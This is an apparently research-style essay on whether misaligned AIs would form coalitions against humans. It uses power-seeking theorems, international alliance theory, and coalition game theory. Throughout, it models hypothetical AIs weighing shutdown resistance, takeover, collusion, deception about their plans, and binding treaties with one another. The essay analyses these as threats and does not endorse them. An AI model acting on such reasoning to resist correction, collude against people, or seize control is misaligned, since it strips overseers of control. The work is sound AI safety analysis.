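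Drexler thought people could build AIs like this and already had practical reasons to. Developers can freeze a model and give it each question separately, so that it has no memory of earlier questions and no plans for later ones. They can also withhold a shared clock, which makes it harder for several AIs to time a joint move. He added that language models learn to predict text, and can imitate an agent with goals without having those goals themselves. He also quoted an argument that training for accurate prediction doesn't encourage instrumentally convergent behavior the way rewarding an AI for achieving things in the world does.

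One objection to Drexler is that if people divide an AI into separate services, either the services will be too limited to matter, or one of them will end up with enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Drexler answered that this confuses two of his arguments, because his claim that people can prevent collusion doesn't assume that anyone has to limit the AIs' intelligence.

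Yudkowsky replied that he could believe relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate with each other, but asked how anyone would use them to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler said that people could use the AIs he had in mind to design and build defenses before the stronger AIs arrived, so that whatever the stronger AIs planned would have little effect. One commenter doubted that the people building the defenses could find such AIs before less careful researchers found a more integrated system.

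Drexler's objection is strong against the idea that all very capable AIs would share an interest in removing humans. But he says he was showing that some sets of AIs wouldn't collude, so others still might. One premise of Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is that people will have strong incentives to build agents. If people do build them, the existence of safer designs won't remove those agents' shared interest.

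### The power-seeking theorems

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the thesis informally. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four co-authors proved theorems that seemed to give part of it a mathematical basis. Most later theorems of this kind build on their model, according to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that the theorems show what people want them to.

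In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It discounts future rewards by γ, as above. Being shut down is a state that the agent can never leave. Turner's group defined the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent can get by starting in *s* and following its best plan, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only future reward, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

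Suppose the agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places, A and B, and stay in either one forever. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 are assigned at random to shutdown, A and B. Under the formula, the power of shutdown is the reward for being off, which averages 2. The power of the room's entrance is the better of the rewards for A and B, which is 3 in four of the six possible orders and 2 in the other two, for an average of about 2.67. The entrance has more power because it leaves more options open. An agent that cares enough about the future will choose shutdown only in the two orders where shutdown has the reward of 3.

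The general theorem applies when one state's options include a copy of another's. For any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A companion theorem shows that, under some further conditions, moving toward the larger set of options also tends to be the best choice. Shutdown leaves an agent with a single option, so most shufflings make staying on the better choice.

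Turner's group then conjectured that far-sighted agents of this kind would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Those other agents would include other AIs as well as humans. The theorems themselves are about a single agent choosing among states, so they support the idea that each AI would want to stay on but don't show whether two such AIs would join forces or fight.

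Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems. The first is that resisting shutdown is different from wanting to disempower humanity. An agent with more power, in the theorems' sense, can better achieve its goals, but the theorems don't establish what it will do with its options, and its goals could be to help people or save the whales.

His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can wander around in forever but never leave. In the small example above, ten dream states would compete with A and B, and the highest reward would fall in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. By the reasoning of the theorems, most agents would choose to go there, and the danger would be easy to remove. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, then counting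 states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

Thorstad's third objection is to arguments that count the ways an agent's values could be shuffled among outcomes. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values over a long list of possible crimes would have him commit one, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become a criminal. Similarly, training doesn't set an AI's values at random, so the number of possible bad goals is weak evidence of how likely it is to have one.

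People defending the theorems online have conceded that the goals an AI might learn are very different from the full range of possible rewards. They present the theorems as a first step, since the behavior of a perfect optimizer is easier to analyze than that of real systems. Thorstad's objections also weaken the alliance claim only to a limited extent, because an AI that wants paperclips for years to come would have a reason to stay on even if the theorems failed completely. It wouldn't choose Dreamland, because there are no paperclips there. It is unclear how many real AIs would resemble this one.

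### How badly misaligned the AIs have to be

Thorstad's more general criticism is more serious here. He argues that agents don't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for many goals, and that those who do don't necessarily pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could likewise find power useful and still refuse to disempower humanity to get it.

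The first premise of the alliance claim therefore requires more than a slight misalignment, such as Thorstad's example of valuing green tea a little too highly. The AI must care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that the harm hardly counts. Suppose ending human control would gain the paperclip AI 200,000 paperclips, but it dislikes human disempowerment as much as losing 300,000. It would then be worse off by its own values and have no wish to join a takeover. If it dislikes disempowerment only as much as losing 50,000 paperclips, ending human control would leave it the equivalent of 150,000 paperclips better off.

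Thorstad doubts that AIs will be misaligned to this degree. The known examples of AIs learning the wrong goal mostly come from simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Modern language models understand what people mean much better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this is weak evidence about what an AI would do with real power, and Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. The paperclip AI could also pass this test, because an AI can understand human morality without caring about it.

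Thorstad reports that Gallow reaches a similar conclusion. Gallow starts with a few constraints on what an AI might desire and finds that very few goals are instrumentally convergent. He does find some tendency to keep options open, but disempowering humans might close options off, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. If humans had no power, the paperclip AI would have no one else to turn to in a conflict with the staple AI.

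## Humans as the common threat: what alliance theory predicts

Two AIs that both want to stay switched on may still fear each other more than they fear people. International relations scholars have spent decades studying a similar question, which side a state joins when several of its neighbors are dangerous, and they can test their answers against centuries of diplomatic history. No such record exists for AIs, so applying these theories to them is reasoning by analogy.

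### Balancing, bandwagoning and profit

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the best-known modern statement of balance-of-power theory. It argues that states care about survival first, so smaller states join the weaker of two coalitions because the stronger one threatens them. If the staple AI followed this rule, it would ignore how humans had treated it and consider only who had the most power.

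Stephen Walt revised the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against whoever threatens them most, and that how threatening a state is depends on its total power, its nearness, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. Nearness matters because a state's ability to use its power falls with distance, according to Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy: The balance of power*. Walt's version helps explain why the coalitions that won the two world wars grew larger than they needed to be.

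Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that both theories describe states that mainly want to keep what they have. Other states want more, and they often join the stronger side for a share of the winnings. In 1500, Ferdinand of Aragon made a secret treaty with Louis XII of France to seize the kingdom of Naples. France and Spain then quarreled over the spoils and fought each other on and off for nearly sixty years.

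This story is closer to the alliance claim than anything in Waltz. Two powerful parties with opposed aims joined forces to take a weaker third party's land. Schweller points out that states need a serious threat to balance but can bandwagon without one. If he is right, AIs might combine against humans even if humans threatened none of them, as long as humans had enough resources worth taking, such as steel mills.

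Misaligned AIs seem more like Schweller's dissatisfied states than Waltz's cautious ones. The paperclip AI has no attachment to its current share of the steel and would presumably join whichever side offered it the most steel at the best odds, which could be the humans. In Schweller's account, a state satisfied with the existing order joins the coalition defending it, even when that coalition is already stronger.

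### How the theories did when tested

Walt tested his theory on alliances in the Middle East after the Second World War, and later on the policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. He found that states facing a significant outside threat balanced against its source far more often than they allied with it. He also found that economic and military aid did relatively little by itself to win allies for the superpowers. This is weak evidence that offering an AI rewards would not be enough to secure its loyalty, though a superpower's aid to a state that already feared its neighbors is a loose comparison.

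Schweller objects to how Walt chose his cases. Every state in the two regions was under threat the whole time, so Walt could not observe what unthreatened states do. Schweller borrows Arnold Wolfers's comparison of a threatened state to a person in a burning house. Almost anyone there would run for the exit, which reveals little about what they would choose on an ordinary day. Walt's findings would be a reasonable guide to what AIs would do if humans threatened all of them with shutdown, but they are a poor guide to AIs that feel safe and see a chance to gain.

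Waltz's theory has fared worse. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and its companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), tested it on premodern and non-European history. The book's eight case studies include the Assyrian empire, the rise of Rome, the Warring States of ancient China, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. If the theory held everywhere, states in these systems would have joined forces against any state that threatened to dominate, and usually stopped it. In case after case, one state came to dominate anyway.

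Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails, and most of them could apply to AIs. Each state wants the others to bear the burden of resisting. States are often unsure which rival is the real danger. An ambitious state can offer some of its opponents a private deal and fight the rest. And states that resist an old power can clear the way for a new one. This last problem is a particular risk for an AI that is weaker than its allies, because they could dominate it once humans lose power.

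A scholar who reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory similarly concluded that its stronger forms don't survive the evidence (*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a 2009 Duck of Minerva blog post about the review). The reviewer saw a case for a weaker form that separates the ways states balance from Waltz's predictions about the result. If states are bad at combining against a dominant power, AIs may be bad at combining against humans, but humans and weaker AIs may be equally bad at combining against one very powerful AI.

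### Three stages

The table shows how humans and the paperclip AI might look to the staple AI on Walt's four factors, at three stages in the changing balance of power between the two. Scores run from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Nearness means how directly a party can reach the machines that the staple AI runs on. The scores are rough judgments, and adding them up is a simplification.

| Stage | Party | Total power | Nearness | Offensive ability | Aggressive intent | Sum |
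|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the hardware | Humans | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| | Paperclip AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Rough parity | Humans | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| | Paperclip AI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| One AI far ahead | Humans | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| | Paperclip AI | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The paperclip AI gets a 3 for intent because it would always like to melt down the world's staples. Humans get a 2 because they might shut the staple AI down but also have uses for it. Both intent scores stay constant, so the sums change only with each party's capabilities.

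As long as humans control the hardware, they are a much greater threat to an AI than a rival AI is, and both Waltz and Walt would expect the AIs to side with each other. Once power is roughly equal, the AIs run much of the economy, and humans still have access to the data centers but could shut them down only by doing ruinous damage to themselves. The rival AI is then slightly more threatening than humans. If governments announced that they meant to shut down every AI, the humans' score for intent would rise to 3 and their total would equal the rival AI's, so the prediction at this stage depends on fairly small changes in behavior. Waltz's theory predicts little here because no party is clearly the strongest.

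Once the paperclip AI is far ahead, the staple AI should instead want to join the humans against it, and the humans should want the staple AI's help. Many people imagine a superintelligence taking over at this stage, when both theories predict that weaker AIs would side with humanity.

But that prediction needs a large qualification. Walt expects states to balance mostly when they are strong enough to make a difference, allies are available, and the war's outcome is still in doubt. Kaufman and colleagues note that the weakest states tend to hide from a dominant power or join it. If the paperclip AI is so far ahead that nobody can stop it, the staple AI gains nothing by fighting and being destroyed alongside the humans, and might accept five mills from the leader in return for not interfering. Schweller describes a similar tactic by Hitler, who let Italy, the Soviet Union and others take part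 of the spoils so that they would not form a coalition against him. Humans and weaker AIs would do best to ally earlier, when the leader is pulling ahead but can still be beaten, though at that point they may not agree on who the leader is.

The same qualification applies when humans control the hardware. The AIs then have the strongest reason to ally, but they are too weak for an alliance to help them much, and a weak AI facing overwhelming human power might do best by cooperating with people. The most dangerous period for humans would fall between that stage and rough parity, when no single AI could defeat humans but several together could. The staple AI would still see humans as the main threat, and an alliance could remove that threat for the first time.

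### When is shutdown worth fighting?

Humans score highly at the first stage largely because they can shut AIs down. How strong a motive this gives an AI depends on how likely shutdown is, how much the AI cares about the future, and how much it would lose by resisting. Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* combines these in a model of one AI and one human authority.

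In the model, the AI earns a reward *r* at every time step it is running. It discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step, as in the power-seeking theorems. At each step, humans shut it down permanently with probability *p*, after which it earns nothing. It can confront the humans at any time, which means taking permanent control. If it does, it loses *C* once and gets no reward for that step, but it then runs forever.

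If the AI never confronts humans, it expects to earn *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)) in total. If it confronts them immediately, it earns γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C*. These are the only two plans that matter, because the model gives the AI nothing to gain by waiting. The AI therefore does better by confronting humans if

*C* < *r* × [γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))]

Suppose the reward *r* is 1 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per step. Cooperation is then worth about 50, and a takeover that loses only the current step's reward is worth 99, so the AI will accept a further loss of up to about 49 steps' reward to remove the risk. With γ at 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, that limit falls below 4 steps' reward. If γ is 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent, the AI will not confront humans even when there is no further loss, because it values later steps too little to give up the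 current step's reward.

The formula also shows how a crackdown can backfire. If humans respond to a far-sighted AI (γ of 0.99) by raising the risk of shutdown from 1 to 5 percent per step, the largest loss it would accept to take over rises from 49 to about 82. Saklakov then lets the humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first. He argues that if the AI would lose nothing by confronting them, there is no stable peace, because humans who know this will shut it down. This assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. He also argues that checking an AI's incentives could be computationally intractable, so in practice humans might shut down an AI that was never going to fight, or trust one that was.

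The model's most important simplification is that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt gets the AI shut down, the far-sighted AI in the first example needs better than a 50 percent chance of success, even if the attempt has no other downside. An AI that doubted it could win alone would need help, and the model is of little use in that case. Saklakov only conjectures that, with several AIs, the arrangement could become unstable if even one of them stood to gain by seizing power.

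### General and selective shutdown

When there is more than one AI, it matters a great deal which ones humans are likely to shut down. In a general shutdown, humans turn off every AI at once, for instance by cutting power to the data centers. In a selective shutdown, they turn off one AI and leave its rivals running. Only a general shutdown threatens all the AIs equally.

Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI each run thirty mills for their human owners, and the owners decide to keep only one AI and give it half of the other's mills, for a total of forty-five. If the paperclip AI thinks it has an even chance of being kept, it expects to run 22.5 mills on average, fewer than the thirty it has now. But if it thinks its chance is better than two in three, it expects more than thirty, so it is better off because humans are willing to shut an AI down. It might even help them find fault with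 the staple AI.

Extending the confrontation model over time gives the same result. Suppose the far-sighted AI, which faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, has a rival with its own separate 1 percent risk. If one is shut down, the survivor takes over its work and earns 2 per step instead of 1. Cooperating with humans is now worth about 67 to each AI instead of 50, because each might outlive the other. A joint takeover that frees both is still worth 99 before subtracting any losses from the takeover itself, so the largest loss either would accept falls from 49 to 32. Escaping alone, while humans can still shut down the rival, is worth nearly 150, so each AI would prefer that to a joint takeover.

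On the other hand, an AI that watches a rival being shut down may conclude that it will be next. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) studies this problem among people whose jobs AI companies are automating away. Artists and writers are among the first to lose work, and people in other jobs see no urgent reason to help them. The model is about people resisting AI, but the mathematics applies to any divided group facing a common threat.

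In the simplest version, two sides fight a series of battles, and each side's chance of winning a battle depends on the size of the forces it sends. A divided side sends one part at a time. Suppose a united human side is twice as strong as two AIs combined. By Park and Tegmark's formula, the AIs win a third of the time if they fight together and about 24 percent of the time if they fight separately. If the humans are only a quarter as strong as the AIs, the AIs win 80 percent of the time together and about 86 percent separately. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best strategy against a sufficiently strong threat. In this example, it stops being the AIs' best strategy once the humans are less than half as strong as the two AIs combined.

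In the model, joining also requires a sacrifice from each member. In the example with strong humans, unity raises the chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points, so an AI should join only if it would sacrifice less than a tenth of what winning would be worth to it. An AI that expects humans to spare it has less to gain from winning and should hold back. Park and Tegmark predict that a movement unites more easily if the members who are still safe realize that the threat to them is serious and close, and if its members care more about the future. Far-sighted AIs would therefore be more willing to confront humans alone and easier to unite.

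Humans might avoid uniting the AIs by learning from Napoleon's mistakes. Schweller argues that the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral countries, several of which had been willing to go along with him. If humans consistently shut down only AIs that had done something wrong, the others would have less reason to combine. But the AIs would have to believe that humans would keep to this rule. If humans shut down one AI because of a flaw in its training, other AIs with the same training could reasonably see this as the start of a general shutdown.

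### Copies, retraining and replacement

The comparison with states is weakest where AIs can do things, or have things done to them, that states can't. For example, an AI can be copied. The paperclip AI could run in fifty data centers, and shutting down forty-nine of them might not stop it. Waltz distinguishes between finding allies and building up one's own strength, which usually takes states years. An AI that faced a threat and had access to enough chips could make more copies of itself, which would share its goals and be easier to trust than the staple AI. Alliances between AIs with different goals become less valuable as copying gets easier.

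Humans can also retrain an AI, changing its goals while leaving it running. Governments sometimes replace an enemy's leaders, but they can't rewrite a whole country's goals. For the paperclip AI, being retrained to make staples may be as bad as being shut down. Saklakov's model leaves out retraining, although humans might use it far more often than shutdown because it leaves them with a working system. Retraining also makes AIs less dependable as allies. If humans retrain the staple AI halfway through a plot with the paperclip AI, it could report the plot.

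Leaders of fragile governments are in a somewhat similar position. Steven David, a critic of Walt whom Schweller discusses, argued that they often fear their enemies at home more than foreign powers, and may side with a hostile foreign power to protect themselves at home. An AI's developer is more like the enemy at home, since it can change the AI from the inside. This would give the staple AI a reason to side with the paperclip AI even if the paperclip AI were the stronger of the two.

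Finally, humans can replace an AI with a new one. New powers such as Russia and the United States repeatedly entered the European system from its edges, and Kaufman and colleagues treat this as one reason no single state came to dominate the continent. Humans could do something similar on purpose by training a new AI whenever an old one became too strong, though the prospect of replacement might push an AI to act early. But replacement need not threaten an AI's final goal. Waltz assumes that states want to survive, whereas the paperclip AI would have no reason to resist a successor that made more paperclips.

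## Which coalitions hold together when humans are the weakest party

An AI that fears humans more than it fears its rivals may still refuse to join an alliance against them, because its partner could turn on it once the humans are gone. Humans who can't beat either of two AIs alone might also still decide which AI wins, which gives each AI a reason to want them on its side. Several theories of how coalitions form among unequal parties imply that the weakest has better prospects than one might guess. These theories are about people and states, and laboratory games and historical cases give them some support, but nobody has tested them on powerful AIs.

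### Why the weakest can be a good partner

The sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of coalitions among three parties in 1956. He assumed that each party wants to control as many of the others as it can, that the stronger member of a pair controls the weaker, and that a pair controls the third party if the pair is stronger. Suppose the paperclip AI has a power of 4, the staple AI 3 and humans 2, so that any two can beat the third. The paperclip AI controls both of the others whichever one it joins, and humans control one party and are controlled by the other either way, so neither has a preference. The staple AI prefers to join humans, because it would then control both of the others. If it joined the paperclip AI, it would control only humans and be controlled by the paperclip AI. It therefore refuses to join the paperclip AI, so the winning pair always includes humans.

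In Caplow's model, humans can join the winning coalition, but their partner controls them. Even if humans helped an AI win, it might end human control and leave its former allies with little.

Another sociologist, William Gamson, developed a theory that is consistent with Caplow's and applies to groups of any size. Gamson expected each member of a coalition to demand a share in proportion to the power it brings, so players prefer the winning coalition with the least total power. In the example, the staple AI would get three-fifths of the winnings with humans but only three-sevenths with the paperclip AI. Humans would get two-fifths with the staple AI and a third with the paperclip AI, so humans and the staple AI are each other's best choice. This fits an experiment by the psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff, in which people played a board game with unequal strengths and the two weaker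 players teamed up most often. The stakes were trivial, though, and a player who lost one round could play the next.

Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, reconstructs the argument of the political scientist William Riker's book *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). Riker argued that when winners gain only what losers lose, players form coalitions just large enough to be sure of winning, because each extra member takes a share of the winnings and leaves one fewer loser to take from. If the paperclip AI has a power of 5, the staple AI 4 and humans 1, winning takes more than 5. The smallest winning coalition is the paperclip AI and the humans, with a combined power of 6, so the staple AI loses.

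Riker applied his theory to the American presidential election of 1824, which the House of Representatives decided in early 1825, with one vote per state. In his account, Andrew Jackson began with eleven states, John Quincy Adams with seven, and William Crawford and Henry Clay with three each. The other three men were hostile to Jackson. As states changed sides, Jackson fell to seven and Adams rose to nine. Adams then won by adding Clay's four, for thirteen of the 24. Jackson, who had started strongest, got nothing, and Clay, who had started tied with Crawford as the weakest, became secretary of state.

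Damiani finds Riker's proof too informal to count as a general theorem. Riker recognized that players who can't tell who will join them recruit more allies than they need, so AIs that hide their strength from one another might want human allies as insurance. His model also assumes that losers would rather accept a defeat than leave. Politicians usually accept defeat because there will be another vote, but humans facing a permanent loss of control would have no later chance to win, and they might do a lot of damage before they lost.

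### No division is safe

Riker's theory often can't predict which coalition will win. In a game with three equal players, he thought theory could not predict which pair would win. Game theorists explain this with the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members by acting on its own. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) uses the core as one way to turn Caplow's and Gamson's theories into mathematical predictions.

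When three parties divide a hundred mills and any two can outvote the third, the core is empty, meaning that no division is stable. Any pair could take all hundred mills, so a stable division would have to give every pair at least a hundred. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 300. That sum counts each party's share twice, so the shares would have to total at least 150 mills, but there are only a hundred.

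Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI agree to take fifty mills each and leave humans nothing. Humans can offer the staple AI sixty and keep forty. The paperclip AI, now with nothing, can offer humans fifty. The staple AI can then offer the paperclip AI sixty, which leaves humans with nothing again. Yudkowsky called cooperation between the AIs without humans the natural equilibrium, but here it is one step in a cycle. The cycle continues only if humans can make offers that an AI believes.

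### The three-way duel

Game theorists have also studied fights in which the weakest party does best. *The Truel*, a post on the blog Structure & Strangeness, describes a mathematical puzzle in which three people with guns take turns firing. The worst shot goes first and hits one time in three, the second person hits one time in two, and the third hits every time.

The worst shot should fire into the air. If it hit the expert, the middle shot would fire at the worst shot next, and if it hit the middle shot, the expert would kill it at once. If the worst shot misses on purpose, the middle shot has to fire at the expert, who is the greater danger. The expert, if still alive, then kills the middle shot for the same reason. The worst shot then fires first at whoever is left. Its chance of surviving is 5 in 12, against 4 in 12 for the expert and 3 in 12 for the middle shot. If it fired at the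 expert on its first turn, its chance would drop to 13 in 36.

Amengual and Toral explain in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* that the best shot in a three-person duel does badly because the other two both aim at that player. *Quantum two and three person duels* notes that this disadvantage appears in many versions of the game, and that three perfect shots don't want to fire at all. Whoever fires first kills one opponent and leaves the other free to fire back.

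The comparison is encouraging for humans only as long as the AIs can't make deals. Suppose the worst shot fires into the air, and the other two have secretly agreed to kill it before they fight each other. The worst shot then has no chance of surviving, the expert's chance rises from one in three to three in four, and the middle shot's stays at one in four. The middle shot would also be better off if the expert made any small concession, such as skipping its first turn in the final duel. But the expert would have to keep that promise when it could win by breaking it.

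### Coalitions that don't turn on themselves

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) study what happens when nobody can be held to a promise in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2008. They look at dictatorships and juntas, where no court can stop a ruling group from purging its own members. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of later research by Egorov and Sonin (2026), lists palace coups and the breakdown of a regime's own support among the dangers that dictators face. Misaligned AIs that had just removed humans would be in a similar position, unless they had built something to enforce their bargains.

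In the model, each party has a fixed amount of power, and a group with more than half of the remaining power can throw out everyone else. Those thrown out get nothing and never return, and the process repeats among the survivors. The final survivors divide the resources in proportion to their power. Each party therefore wants above all to survive, and then wants the survivors' combined power to be as small as possible, because that makes its own share larger.

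A group is self-enforcing if it doesn't contain a smaller self-enforcing group that is strong enough to throw out the rest. The definition refers to itself, but always to smaller groups, so one can find the survivors by working upward:

1. Every single party is self-enforcing, because nobody is left to turn on it.
2. A pair is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal. Otherwise the stronger one has more than half of the pair's power and throws out the weaker.
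3. A group of three is self-enforcing if no single member, and no self-enforcing pair, has more than half of the trio's power. Larger groups work the same way.
4. Among the self-enforcing groups with more than half of everyone's power, the one with the least power survives. If no smaller group qualifies, everyone stays.

Acemoglu and his co-authors also prove that a game in which players propose groups and cast votes weighted by their power leads to the same survivors. The set of survivors is unique unless two groups have exactly equal power.

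On this theory, a coalition lasts when the groups that could break it up would not last themselves. Two people of unequal power can't trust each other, because the stronger has no further use for the weaker. Three people of unequal power can trust each other if none is stronger than the other two combined, because any two who threw out the third would be left as an unequal pair. An earlier version, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), concludes that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

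### Four cases

In the cases below, each AI's name is its power, so AI-5 has a power of 5.

Suppose first that AI-3, AI-4 and AI-5 face humans with a power of 10. Humans are the strongest party, but they have less than half of the total power of 22. The three AIs have 12 together, so they throw the humans out, and they stay together because none of them outweighs the other two. Humans can't prevent this by recruiting one or two of the AIs, because they would have more than half the power in any such coalition and could then throw out their partners. For example, if humans and AI-5 threw out the others, humans would have 10 of the remaining 15 and could throw out AI-5 as well.

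Next, suppose two AIs with a power of 5 each face humans with a power of 1. Neither AI has more than half of their combined power of 10, so neither could eliminate the other once the humans were gone. Their alliance is therefore self-enforcing, and it eliminates the humans, raising each AI's share of total power from about 45 percent to 50. This case is the closest match to the usual picture of AIs allying against humanity, but the result depends on the two AIs being exactly equal. If their powers were 5.1 and 4.9, the stronger would eliminate the weaker as soon as the humans were gone. The weaker would foresee this and refuse to ally, so all three parties would survive. It would be a remarkable coincidence for two AIs with different goals to have exactly equal power, though AIs that couldn't tell which of them was stronger might behave as if they were equal.

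If AI-5 has 5 units of power, AI-4 has 4 and humans have 1, everyone survives. The two AIs could throw the humans out, but AI-5 would then have 5 of the remaining 9 units and could throw out AI-4. AI-4 therefore protects the humans, even if it doesn't care about them. AI-5 can't act alone, because it has exactly half of the power and needs more than half. The humans wouldn't help it throw out AI-4, because they can see that it would throw them out afterward. This argument is about power. A separate legal argument is that robbing humans weakens the property rules that protect AIs from one another.

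Finally, suppose AI-3, AI-4 and AI-5 share the world with humans at 1. The alliance of the three AIs is self-enforcing, as it was when humans had 10, and it has 12 of the 13. But AI-3 and AI-4 do better by joining the humans. That group has 8, which is more than half of 13, and AI-4 has exactly half of the 8, so it can't throw out the other two. AI-4's share rises from 33 percent in the alliance of AIs to 50 percent in this group, and AI-3's rises from 25 percent to 37.5. The group throws out AI-5, and the humans survive with an eighth of everything.

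The last column of the table shows what happens if a group needs more than 65 percent of the power present, instead of more than half, to throw out the rest.

| AIs | Humans | Riker's smallest winning group | Survivors if a majority wins | Survivors if winning takes over 65 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 10 | The three AIs | The three AIs | AI-3, AI-4 and humans |
| 5, 5 | 1 | One AI and humans | The two AIs | The two AIs |
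| 5, 4 | 1 | AI-5 and humans | Everyone | AI-5 and AI-4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 | AI-3 and AI-4 | AI-3, AI-4 and humans | AI-4 and AI-5 |

Riker asked which coalitions could win. Acemoglu and his co-authors also asked what the winners would do next, so the coalitions that survive in their analysis often differ from Riker's. For example, AI-3 and AI-4 can win without humans, but AI-3 doesn't want that alliance because AI-4 could then turn on it.

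The higher threshold changes the result for humans in three of the four cases. If it takes much more than half the power to throw someone out, AI-5 can no longer get rid of AI-4 once the humans are gone, so AI-4 can safely help remove them. Weak humans then lose every time. Humans with a power of 10 gain from the higher threshold, because the three AIs together no longer have enough power to meet it. The AIs' fear of each other protects humans only as long as AIs can easily attack each other. Technology that favors defense would make each AI safer from its rivals, and could make an alliance against humans easier to hold together.

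### Twenty superintelligences

The theory also bears on Yudkowsky's world of humanity and twenty superintelligences. If the AIs were equally strong, eleven could throw out the other nine, but the eleven wouldn't last, because seven of them could then throw out the other four. Acemoglu and his co-authors show that if powers are nearly equal and a majority wins, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can rule. If we ignore humans, fifteen of the twenty AIs would survive.

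Among twenty AIs and humans with a little power, tiny differences in power decide whether the humans survive. If the humans have less power than the small gaps between the AIs, they are eliminated along with five AIs. If they have more power than the gap between any seven of the AIs and any other seven, they count as a full member. The lasting group that leaves its AIs the most is then fourteen AIs and the humans, who take a smaller share than a fifteenth AI would. If all twenty AIs are exactly equal, sixteen of them survive without humans.

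The *Non-Democracies* paper studies this sensitivity and works out when a ruling coalition is robust to small changes in power and when it is fragile. The sensitivity gives humans a reason to be wary of taking comfort from any particular set of numbers. Real power also isn't a single number that everyone can read, since an AI might have great influence over one country's electricity and none over another's army.

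### Power that changes hands

The model holds each survivor's power fixed, but winners usually take what the losers had. If AI-3, AI-4 and AI-5 throw out humans with a power of 10 and divide that power equally, the trio stays balanced. If AI-5 gains over two points more than the other two combined, it outweighs the two of them together and throws them out. AI-3 and AI-4 therefore have a reason to agree before attacking on who gets which human assets, and to call off the attack if they can't. They might easily agree in advance on how to divide steel mills, but it would be harder to prevent AI-5 from copying itself onto every captured data center in the first hour.

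Power can also shift without an attack. In the case where AI-5, AI-4 and humans all survive, AI-5 needs only a small gain to have more than half of the total, so it can wait for humans to hand over more of the economy. Once AI-5 passes half, AI-4 and the humans will lose everything. AI-4 therefore has a strong reason to slow AI-5 down, or to keep humans powerful by warning them about AI-5 or doing their work honestly. But that reason lasts only as long as AI-4 expects to stay weaker than AI-5. If AI-4 thinks it will soon catch up, it may prefer to wait too.

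### If AIs can bind themselves

Merging into a joint successor, or a treaty written into new chips like the one in *AI 2027*, would let AIs keep promises that they would otherwise break. The "who is next" argument then fails, because AI-5 could bind itself never to turn on AI-4, and the two could safely throw out the humans. AI-5's share would rise from 50 percent to about 56, and AI-4's from 40 to 44. In the case with AI-3, AI-4, AI-5 and humans, AI-3 and AI-4 would no longer need humans to keep the peace between them. They could throw out AI-5 and the humans and take 43 and 57 percent, respectively.

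The effect is very different if humans can also make binding agreements. AI-5 gets about 56 percent in an alliance with AI-4 but 83 percent in an alliance with humans, because humans add just enough power to win and ask for little. AI-4 then loses everything, and humans get 17 percent, more than the 10 percent they had when nobody could promise anything. These shares assume that partners always divide in proportion to power. If AI-5 could bargain freely, it would make AI-4 and the humans compete to ally with it and keep nearly everything, since neither can win without it.

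So better promises don't always hurt humans. They hurt humans most if AIs can make them only to one another, as Dai and Yudkowsky expect. Partial enforcement might be enough for an attack, because an AI that thinks a treaty will probably hold can join if the gain outweighs the risk of being attacked next. In this example, AI-4 would gain only about four percentage points and would lose its entire 40 percent if the treaty failed, so it would sign only if the treaty were at least 90 percent reliable.

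### Whether fewer partners are better

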